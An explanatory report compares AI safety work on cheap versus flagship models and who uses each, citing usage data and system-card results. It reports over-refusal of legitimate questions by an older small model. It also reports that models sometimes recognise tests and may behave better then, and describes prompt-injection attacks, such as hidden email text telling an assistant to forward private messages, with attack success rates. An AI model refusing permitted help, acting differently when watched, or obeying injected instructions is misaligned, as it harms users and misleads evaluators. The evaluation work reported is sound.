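# How AI Safety Effort Is Divided Between Frontier Models and Cheaper Ones, and Who Uses Each

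## What are model tiers, and what does the claim of uneven safety say?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually offer several, from an expensive model for hard problems to a cheap one for everyday questions and bulk work. A model's tier is its place in this range. The claim of uneven safety is that developers put most of their safety work into their most expensive models, while people in poorer countries mostly use the cheapest ones.

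OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, for example, assign GPT-6 Luna to people on ChatGPT's free plan and GPT-6 Sol to subscribers on Plus, which costs $20 a month according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could also choose an option that ran on GPT-6 Astra, the top model in the range. Two people could therefore ask the same question about a child's fever in the same app and get answers from different models. Others use a cheap model without opening a chatbot, through an app made by a deployer, which is an organisation that builds a service on someone else's model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, marketed its small model Haiku 4.5 to deployers, and its *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists "powering free tier products" among the model's uses.

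When OpenAI made an earlier Luna the free default in August 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* argued that many free users are unaware of the difference between the free and paid models because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the model free users had before. Both points are true, but the first compares Luna with the current paid model and the second compares it with the previous free one. The choice of comparison matters a good deal when deciding what anyone owes free users.

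### How a range of models works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three tiers: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that only paying customers could use Sol at its July release. A month later, free users got unlimited text chats with Luna, a change that OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presented as widening access.

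Anthropic currently offers four tiers of model. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word, and pay more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable, and Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus. Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 and $0.50, an eightieth of the Fable price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model is available in the Claude app on paid plans.

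A model's tier is relative to other models and changes quickly. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and matched its performance on most work. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company's flagship may fall short of that, and last year's frontier model may be weaker than this year's cheap one. So a study of cheap models from 2024 describes products that few free users of a major chatbot still encounter, although people who downloaded those models may still be running them.

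### Small, cheap and open are separate properties

People arguing about "cheaper models" often conflate size, price and openness. Size is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Price is what a user or deployer pays. A model is open, or open-weight, if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters (also called weights), whatever its size.

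Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for "small" models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 7 billion parameters as its upper limit because most families of small models include a version of that size. This limit is workable because models below it can run on a phone, a laptop or a single cheap server.

The table below compares five models. Anthropic publishes prices but no parameter counts. The sizes for the Chinese company DeepSeek come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the prices come from DeepSeek. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025) gives the figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

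| Model | Parameters | Price per million tokens, read / written | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | unpublished | $8 / $40 | closed |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | unpublished; Anthropic calls it small | from $0.10 / $0.50 | closed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | $0.435 / $0.87 | open |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | $0.14 / $0.28 | open |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | free to download | open |

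DeepSeek-V4-Pro is cheap and open, but it is more than 200 times the size of the largest model that Wang and colleagues would count as small. Even V4-Flash, the lower of DeepSeek's two tiers, is about 40 times that limit. V4-Pro's price is low partly because it uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only a fraction of the parameters (49 billion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion) process each token. The computation needed for an answer depends on that active fraction, but the machine must still hold the whole model in memory. V4-Pro is therefore cheap to rent but far too large to run on a laptop.

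Haiku 5.5 is small and cheap but closed, so users can reach it only through Anthropic or a company that resells access. The third combination is small and open. gpt-oss-20b is open, but it has 21 billion parameters, three times the 7-billion line, and counts as small only because it can run on a consumer machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

It fits into that memory because of quantisation, which means storing parameters at lower precision. At the usual two bytes each, 21 billion parameters would take up 42 gigabytes. Developers can also make a cheaper model through distillation, in which they train a small "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher" so that it picks up much of the teacher's behaviour at a fraction of the running cost. Wang and colleagues list a third technique, pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little.

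Each property raises a different worry about safety. Small size may limit how much a model can learn, including how much caution. A low price affects who uses the model and how many people do. Open weights let outsiders undo the developer's safety work on copies the developer cannot recall. So a test of downloadable models with 2 billion parameters is weak evidence about Luna or Haiku, and evidence about Luna is no guide to DeepSeek.

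### What safety effort consists of

Safety tuning is training after the main training run that teaches a model to avoid harmful, false or manipulative answers. It changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model keeps its effects, at least until someone removes them with further training.

Before release, developers also have staff and outside specialists try to draw harmful answers out of the model. They increasingly use software to do this at scale, and OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on one automated search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. Developers publish the results in a system card, which is a report on a model's safety tests, or in a shorter model card. These reports let deployers, regulators and researchers see what the developer checked and what it left out, though publishing them does not directly protect users.

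Product-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and standing instructions that a company adds around a model. In the GPT-5.6 products, these include classifiers that check the model's output as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer midway, and systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions in ChatGPT, describes protections for teenagers that include both safety tuning and product-level safeguards. Extra training against romantic roleplay changes the model itself, while prompts to take a break and tools for parents are part of the product and are not included in a model's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that phones' limited memory and computing power make it hard to run a content filter alongside a model on the device.

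The last component is replacing old models, along with any flaws found in them since release. It is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary product management. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had set a date for withdrawing a model family it had released only in July. Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from its app's menu in January. A company that runs its own models can move every user of its app to a newer one. It has less control over deployers, who may stay on an older version for as long as the company sells it, and no control over a model file on someone's laptop.

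Developers do not publish what they spend on safety for each model. OpenAI's figure of 700,000 hours covers the GPT-5.6 launch without a breakdown by tier. Outsiders have to infer how a company divides its effort from the components above: which tests each model got, which models' results appear in the card, and which safeguards each product has.

Such inferences can be wrong. The July system card lists newly added classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, and OpenAI ran one test, a simulation of how the model would behave in real conversations, only on Sol. These differences may reflect lower risk or timing rather than more attention to the flagship, since OpenAI also writes that it fitted the safeguards to each model's capabilities and was still extending the simulation method. Promotional language is even less reliable evidence. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said Sol had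 the company's most robust safeguards to date, and two weeks later the system card used nearly the same words about the launch of all three models.

No disclosure would fully separate the safety effort spent on each model, because work on one can benefit another. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes training methods informed by the company's most advanced internal models. If a cheap model inherits methods, data and filters from an expensive one, counting only the effort spent on it directly would understate its protection.

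### How researchers put a number on safety

The most common measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely. Many papers call it the attack success rate. OpenAI reports the complement, the share of answers that are not unsafe, so a score of 0.95 in its system cards corresponds to a harmful-answer rate of 5 percent. The rate depends heavily on the requests. Some tests use openly harmful requests and others disguise them. OpenAI builds its test sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, so its scores don't represent ordinary traffic. The rates of two models are seldom comparable unless both took the same test.

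A model that refused every request would score zero for harmful answers but be useless. Researchers therefore also look at over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests, as when a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and gets a lecture instead of an answer. Such a refusal can also harm someone who has no doctor nearby.

Both measures can change with the language of the question. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training and testing models. Researchers commonly class Hausa as low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers. A harmful-answer rate from an English test may not hold when someone questions the same model in Hausa.

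### The claim in four links

Spelled out, the claim of uneven safety has four parts:

1. Developers concentrate their safety effort on frontier models.
2. Cheaper models are less safe as a result.
3. Poorer people use those cheaper models more than richer people do.
4. Someone therefore owes those users more protection than they now get.

The claim about effort could be false even if flagships get the longest system cards, because models can share safety work, as just described. It could also be true of only some kinds of developer. A group that releases a single small model with open weights may have no frontier model to favour, unlike a company with a range of closed models.

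The claim that cheaper models are "less safe as a result" combines an observation with a cause. These models might give more harmful answers because developers neglected them, or because a small network has less capacity to learn when to refuse. More of the same training would help in the first case, but perhaps not in the second. "Safe" can also mean either refusing to help with harm or giving sound advice to someone who means no harm. A weak model has a kind of advantage in the first sense, since it may know too little to be useful to a criminal, but its weakness makes its advice worse.

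Poorer people do not necessarily depend more on cheap models than richer people do. Many people in rich countries use free plans, and many in poor countries use no chatbot. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that low-income countries, the lowest of the Bank's income groups, account for under one percent of ChatGPT use. (Figures for low-income countries and for the "Global South" are not interchangeable, because the "Global South" is a wider and looser category that includes much richer countries.) The Bank promotes what it calls small AI, which means affordable tools on everyday devices that identify crop pests from a photo or help screen for tuberculosis. Such tools need not contain a language model, so their spread does not show that small language models are spreading.

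The last part is a moral claim, and no measurement can establish it. Someone may accept the three factual parts and still think that offering a free model wrongs nobody if it is better than no model, or reject the first part and still think that companies owe more care to users who have no doctor or lawyer to check an answer with. A proportional obligation is a duty that grows with some stated quantity, and much depends on which quantity that should be. If it is a model's capability, the heaviest duties apply to frontier models, which is roughly where the claim says the effort already goes. If it is the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, the duties that apply to a cheap model used by very many people could be as heavy as those for a flagship, and someone would still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or a government should bear them.

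## Which models do people in low-income countries use?

Researchers would need data on three groups to tell whether poorer people use cheaper models more than richer people do. The groups are people who open a chatbot themselves, developers who choose a model to build a product on, and people who get a model's answers through a clinic, school or text-message service without choosing the model. Researchers have usable data only on the first group, and those data mostly show which website people visited, not which model answered them.

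### People who open a chatbot themselves

In the first three months of 2026, 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product (one that produces text or images, for example), compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's next edition put the second-quarter figures at 28.8 and 16.2 percent. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed over that period, rising from 1.75 to 1.78.

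*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft arrives at such figures. The company starts with usage data from Windows computers and keeps only people who use their computer for at least 90 minutes a month. For each country, it takes the share of these people who visit an AI site such as ChatGPT or Gemini, multiplies it by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, and scales the result up for phones. The last step matters most in poor countries, where people with low incomes usually go online by phone. It assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as general web use. If computer owners are a richer and better educated minority, the estimate will overstate how many phone owners use AI.

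Data from the poorest countries are also thin. Misra and colleagues pooled eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Uganda and Burundi, and gave them a single rate of AI use, 6.4 percent. Very few people in Burundi are online, so applying the regional rate there implies that 55 percent of Burundian internet users use AI, compared with 45 percent in France, which is hard to believe. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells an AI assistant, Copilot, and owns a large stake in OpenAI.

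World Bank researchers used a different method and got much lower numbers. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) used estimates of visits to the 60 most popular AI sites from the web-traffic company Semrush. ChatGPT received 77 percent of those visits in April 2025. That month, 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries visited it. The share was far lower in the two middle-income groups, at 5.8 percent in the upper and 4.7 percent in the lower, and only 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Only about 27 percent of people in low-income countries had internet access in 2024, so 0.7 percent of internet users is roughly two in every thousand people. Dividing visits by visits per user gives about 800,000 ChatGPT users in all low-income countries.

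Misra and colleagues, by contrast, found that 23 percent of internet users in 15 countries with low internet access used AI, slightly above the average elsewhere. They concluded that limited access holds these countries back more than lack of demand. Their figure is higher than the World Bank's partly because the 15 include Pakistan, Guatemala and Côte d'Ivoire, which are not low-income countries. But the Gambia is a low-income country, and Microsoft's estimate for internet users there is also 23 percent, more than 30 times the World Bank's average for low-income countries. Liu and colleagues counted only ChatGPT for the World Bank figure and missed some phone app use, so it is probably too low. Microsoft's estimate is probably too high because it extrapolates from computer owners. By either method, most people in low-income countries were not using any chatbot in 2025.

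### Who is on the free plans

Neither source records whether people paid, so the tier they used can only be inferred. A year of ChatGPT Plus, which comes with a better model than the free plan, costs $240. That is more than Burundi's annual economic output per person, which Misra and colleagues list as $193. It is about 40 percent of Malawi's output per person and 0.3 percent of Norway's. Most likely, only a few ChatGPT users in low-income countries paid the full price.

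Most free users may nevertheless live in rich countries. The World Bank figures imply that ChatGPT had about 317 million users in high-income countries in April 2025 and about 228 million everywhere else. Even if nobody in the second group paid, people in high-income countries would have been the majority of free users unless more than 28 percent of them (about 89 million people) subscribed. Press reports that spring put OpenAI's subscribers worldwide at only about 20 million. Use has grown a great deal since then, and the balance may have shifted. Poorer users are probably more likely to be on the cheap tier, but these figures don't support the claim that they make up most of its users. A developer that improved its free model in 2025 would have helped more people in rich countries than in poor ones.

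Some people in poorer countries have also had free access to paid plans. In 2025, OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest subscription. Google offered customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of its AI Pro plan, and Jio's rival Airtel gave its customers a year of Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service. For a time, some people in India could therefore use a higher tier than free users in richer countries. However, these offers were temporary, and India is a lower-middle-income country, not a low-income one. Google's offer also required an unlimited 5G plan, which excluded anyone with a basic phone.

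### DeepSeek's users

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company whose models reach people that American companies do not. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to price, because DeepSeek's chatbot is free and requires no credit card, and partly to promotion in Africa through partners such as the telecoms company Huawei.

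Poverty does not explain the highest of these shares. American services face restrictions in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and none of the three is a low-income country; the World Bank classes Russia as high-income. The figures for these places may also be unreliable, since Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek, and presents DeepSeek's rise as part of a race between the United States and China to spread their models. That is no reason to dismiss the estimates, but an independent count would be useful.

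The World Bank data allow a rough check. In April 2025, DeepSeek received 6.6 percent of visits to the top 60 tools, a distant second to ChatGPT. The table shows where each chatbot's visits came from. The last column excludes China, which accounted for a fifth of DeepSeek's visits.

| Country income group | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | DeepSeek without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58% | 44% | 55% |
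| Upper-middle | 23% | 40% | 25% |
| Lower-middle | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| Low | 0.2% | close to zero | close to zero |

*Calculated from figures in Liu and colleagues.*

Outside China, visits to DeepSeek's free chatbot were spread across income groups in almost the same way as visits to ChatGPT, so DeepSeek did not draw a noticeably poorer set of countries, at least in its first months. Adoption in Africa may have grown since, and Semrush's coverage of phone apps is incomplete. But DeepSeek's worldwide share of visits is small. Even if use in Africa were four times that in other regions, the top of the "two to four times" range, its share there would be about a quarter, and most African users would still be using something else.

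DeepSeek also fits awkwardly into an argument about tiers. With no subscription to sell, it had no better plan to reserve for richer customers.

### Developers choosing a model

Web traffic data show almost nothing about developers. Liu and colleagues note that their data omit models that companies run on their own machines and requests sent through an API, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Both kinds of use are growing. No one has published a count of the models that developers in low-income countries build on, so the best available guide is what each option costs.

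Suppose a charity answers a million text messages a month, and each one requires the model to read 500 tokens, including the charity's instructions, and write 200. At list prices, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $12,000 a month, DeepSeek-V4-Flash $126, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at its starting price, $150. Few charities would pay for Fable if one of the others did the job adequately. DeepSeek's model is open and Haiku is closed, but they cost nearly the same, so price gives a developer a reason to choose a cheap model but not necessarily an open one. A developer might choose an open model for other reasons, because they can retrain it on a local language, run it where the connection is poor, or keep patients' records in the country.

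The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. According to the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the open share of newly released "notable" models has fallen steadily since 2020. The Bank considers conditions for adapting other people's models favourable now but says they may not last. It also finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. This suggests that many developers in middle-income countries can adapt a model, but it doesn't show how many can in low-income countries.

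Developers in rich countries face the same prices. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were using Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress how common it is. Even so, their examples are large, well-funded firms that could afford a frontier model.

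The World Bank also uses cheaper models. Its disclosure of the AI used in preparing the World Development Report lists DeepSeek Chat, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, alongside more expensive Claude models, for coding and labelling data. Sorting thousands of documents is a typical use for a cheap model, even at a well-funded organisation. A weakness in such a model could affect an Airbnb customer or a Bank economist as well as a farmer in Malawi, although the customer and the economist are more likely to have someone who checks the output.

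### Public and charitable services

Many people in low-income countries may first encounter AI through a service that someone else runs. The World Bank is promoting this route through its "small AI" strategy, which helps governments remove policy barriers and supports companies that test and expand affordable tools. Its examples include lightweight tutoring software that it credits with learning gains comparable to an extra year of school. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* makes the economic case for this strategy, arguing that poorer countries gain most by adapting task-specific tools to local needs and languages, and little by building their own frontier models.

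The World Development Report finds that governments in lower-income countries "overwhelmingly rely on predictive AI", which means systems that forecast or classify. These governments mostly use it to support officials' decisions, analyse maps and satellite images, and issue early warnings. Tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests do not apply to a flood forecasting system, because nobody can prompt it to give a harmful answer, though its forecasts can still be dangerously wrong.

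Services that do use language models have run on quite different tiers. Three documented examples come from Kenya and Nigeria:

- Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used a tool called AI Consult that checked clinicians' decisions during patient visits. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.
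- Secondary school pupils in Edo State, Nigeria, practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated the programme in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*.
- Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan charity, answers text messages from pregnant women and new mothers. It built UlizaLlama, a Swahili version of Meta's open-weight Llama model with 7 billion parameters, for this service, and passes urgent cases to a human help desk.

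GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both been OpenAI flagships, so pupils and patients in two fairly poor places were getting help from models near the top of the range. UlizaLlama is right at the limit for a small model. Three cases are too few to show whether flagship or small models are more common, and projects that researchers choose to evaluate may have bigger budgets than others. The cases do show that poor users aren't always on a cheap tier. In each one, the clinic, charity or school programme chose the model. Safeguards also differed, and in the Nairobi clinics a trained clinician stood between the model and the patient.

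People with basic phones may use larger models than people with smartphones. The World Bank reports that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than own a smartphone, and in low-income countries many have no phone at all. The poorest phone owners can't run even a small model on their phones. If one of them texts a question to an advice service, the answer comes from a model on a server, and that model can be as large as the service can afford. People with a mid-priced smartphone and an unreliable connection are more likely to use a small model on the device.

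It is often unclear whether these services help. The World Development Report concludes that few AI health projects have been evaluated well enough to justify using them on a large scale. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. A ministry choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one will rarely find a study that compares them in clinics like its own.

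### What national averages hide

Daniel Björkegren, an economist writing for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, objects to drawing conclusions about poor people from figures for poor countries. Anthropic's data, for instance, show that Claude users in countries with low adoption are more likely than others to use it for programming. AI also completes requests more successfully when they come from countries with less education on average. Both results are less surprising given that early users in a low-income country tend to be its wealthier residents. These users may do office work and speak English or French, and their needs resemble those of people in rich countries.

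The World Bank's traffic data fit this explanation. ChatGPT users in low-income countries visited the site 12.4 times in April 2025, compared with 8 times in high-income countries. A small group of professionals using it for work would produce that pattern, but so would several people sharing one computer. If Björkegren is right, a good part of the 0.7 percent may be lawyers, students and programmers in capital cities, so even that figure is weak evidence about the poor.

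Some poorer people do use these tools. Björkegren and his colleagues found that a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search. The teachers mostly looked up facts, but also asked for lesson plans and for advice on insurance claims and difficult conversations with supervisors. Björkegren also cites research in which health was among the main topics gig workers in India and Brazil asked ChatGPT about. A mistaken answer may matter more to such users than to a programmer who can test the code.

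AI companies already hold data that could show how common such users are. Björkegren proposes that they publish, for each country, the proportion of users with cheap and expensive phones, how much use comes through apps, voice or text messages, and how much is rural or urban. They could also compare the languages people write in with the country's first languages, and report how often people give up in each one. He notes that AI would have spread very differently if 95 percent of Claude requests in India were in English than if 40 percent were in local languages. He expects that much of the use in low-income countries comes from wealthier people with computers or better phones, and that some countries have almost no rural use.

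Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. But Misra and colleagues list the same 8.9 percent usage rate for Malawi as for Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, which looks like another pooled estimate. Company data on how many requests are made in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, and how often people abandon them would be far more informative.

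Björkegren is interested in whether AI reaches the poor, but he does not ask companies to report which model each group gets. A company that runs its own chatbot could easily add this, since it knows which model produced every answer. It could publish the share of messages from cheap phones that went to its smallest model, alongside the same share for expensive phones. For services built on its API, the company usually sees requests from the service's server and not from the user's phone, so the clinics and charities running those services would have to supply the phone data. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies that other people run.

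## How much safety work do closed developers do on their cheaper models?

AI companies publish safety results for models in different tiers, but not who gets which model. Comparing models from one developer is fairer than comparing across companies, because the developer uses the same policy to decide which answers count as harmful and usually runs the same tests on each model. Anthropic has released enough results to make this comparison for two generations of its small model, Haiku. OpenAI's documents allow only a rougher comparison.

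### Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude models of 2025

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 with its own system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) includes two single-message tests, one with requests that broke Anthropic's usage rules and the other with legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Harmless answers to violating requests | Refusals of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
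| Haiku 4.5 | 99.38% | 0.02% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% | 0.02% |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Haiku 3.5, the previous small model | 99.72% | 4.26% |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied, given margins of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Haiku did slightly better than Opus 4.1, a larger and more expensive model, though Opus was about two months older.

Haiku 3.5 gave the fewest harmful answers of the four, but it refused about one legitimate question in 23. It would not tell parents the warning signs of radicalisation, or list common health conditions among survivors of labour trafficking. Haiku 4.5 answered both questions. It also did much better in conversations of up to 15 turns where a simulated user gradually tried to draw out harmful content. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25 percent of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5 percent of the time in any area, largely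 in line with Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's more expensive models were not consistently better on political balance. Anthropic asked each model to argue opposing sides of the same issues, then looked for pairs of answers that differed substantially in length, tone or willingness to engage. It found such differences in 10 percent of pairs from Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three models tested, 3.3 percent from Sonnet 4.5, and 14 percent from Opus 4.1, the most expensive.

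Anthropic gave its small model, Haiku 4.5, noticeably less attention in its tests for catastrophic risks. The company assigns models to AI Safety Levels, which require stricter protections for more capable models. It had released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under level 3. For Haiku 4.5, it ran automated tests in biology and autonomy to confirm that the model did not need level 3. It then chose level 2 because it judged the model's weapons risks to be limited. Haiku 4.5 had performed about as well as Sonnet 4, an older model also under level 2.

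All these scores may be too favourable, because Haiku 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, that Haiku 4.5 recognised the test in about 9 percent of scenarios in one behavioural audit. Sonnet 4.5 had the same tendency, so test recognition is unlikely to explain why the two models tied.

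### Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released the next Haiku in October 2026. The table compares it with its predecessor and with Opus 5.5, using results from the Transparency Hub. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds in its products.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
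| Chance that a hidden-instruction attack succeeds within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

The coding test consisted of 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, and each model got every request ten times. Haiku 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to about two of the 61 requests. Opus 5.5 is also unusually permissive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and helped most often with legitimate or ambiguous security work. Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2 percent of the harmful coding requests, and Mythos 5.1, which only selected customers can use, refused 88.5 percent. Haiku 5.5 is therefore roughly level with the larger models, and its improvement on Haiku 4.5 is much bigger than any difference between tiers. Haiku's rate of helping with permitted security requests also rose, from 88.7 to 98.9 percent, so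 the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything.

The last row of the table concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. For example, an email might contain hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward its owner's private messages. Here the tiers do differ, as an attacker was seven times as likely to succeed against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 0.2 percent of the time in coding and 4.0 percent when it used software tools, but 24.4 percent when it operated a computer through its screen. This matters because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the model for browser use, among other jobs.

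Haiku 5.5 did better in a different test, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one in a thousand attempts worked, compared with 58 percent in coding and 19 percent in computer use against Haiku 4.5. But Gray Swan, the security company that supplied the attacker, had trained it on earlier Claude models, so it was probably better at exploiting the old Haiku's weaknesses than the new one's. The 24.4 percent figure deserves more weight for anyone planning to let Haiku 5.5 browse unsupervised.

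Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore deploys the model with the same automated filters against such requests that it used for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It assessed the danger with automated tests, without human experts or participants, because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier. That is reasonable if the only question is how dangerous the model could be. Haiku scored below Opus 5 on all four automated tests for this kind of help, and more capable models had already stayed below Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

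But expert testing can also find faults that matter outside weapons research. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 noticed that it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature by relying on abstracts, and that users without expertise missed some of its errors. Anthropic took this as evidence that Opus could not replace a weapons scientist. A nurse or an agricultural adviser would want to know about the same fault for other reasons, and the fact that Haiku is less capable is no reason to expect the fault to be less common in it.

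Anthropic also matches its cybersecurity safeguards to each model's capability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 has stricter safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but lighter ones than the more advanced Claude models. In a test of multi-stage attacks with the safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3 percent of the challenges, compared with 46.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6 percent for Opus 5.5. Applying the strictest safeguards to Haiku would mostly have blocked legitimate security work.

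Haiku 5.5 also gave harmless answers to 99.71 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.82 percent of harmless ones, according to Pogorelec. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.38 percent that Haiku 4.5 scored in 2025, because the tests were different. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 4.5 refused 3.05 percent of harmless requests, whereas a year earlier Anthropic had put the figure at 0.02 percent. The model was the same, but Anthropic had been making its tests harder because recent models scored almost perfectly on the old ones, and it ran this one with the Claude app's standing instructions. The fall from 3.05 to 0.82 percent is better evidence of improvement.

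These results are only indirect evidence of effort, since Haiku 5.5 may have learned some of its good behaviour from text generated by other models in its training data. But they do count against the idea that Anthropic's small model gives harmful answers more readily because the company neglected it.

### Eleven larger models and no small one

Anthropic has been much slower to replace its small model than its large ones. In the 51 weeks between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, it released no other small model. Over the same period it released eleven larger models to the general public (six versions of Opus, three of Sonnet and two of Fable) and gave selected partners three versions of Mythos. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that Haiku 4.5 was "very much showing its age".

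Meanwhile, anyone using a product built on Haiku had the safety training of October 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic had nearly eliminated one fault in its larger models. On a set of harmless requests written to look suspicious, Opus 4.6 refused 0.04 percent and Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01 percent. (Sonnet 4.5, from the same period as Haiku 4.5, refused 8.5 percent, so the difference was a matter of age and not size.)

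The models differed more seriously in how well they resisted hidden instructions. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against that model and 5.9 percent of the time against Sonnet 5. If the benchmark changed little between July and October, the 83.2 percent for Haiku 4.5 means that a small business using Haiku to read its customers' emails that summer had a far weaker defence than one using Sonnet. Additional protections could have narrowed the difference, but the business might have had to build them itself.

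Some delay may be unavoidable if a company uses its larger models to help train its small one. That could explain the 15 days between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but it is unlikely to explain a year-long delay during which Anthropic released five earlier versions of Opus. OpenAI updated Luna from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 between July and September 2026, so a developer can update its cheapest model quickly when it wants to.

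Until Haiku 5.5, deployers who wanted an Anthropic model with newer training than Haiku 4.5 had to pay for a larger one. By late September, the cheapest current alternative was Sonnet 5.5, at twice Haiku 4.5's price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, although the same text counts as about 30 percent more tokens.

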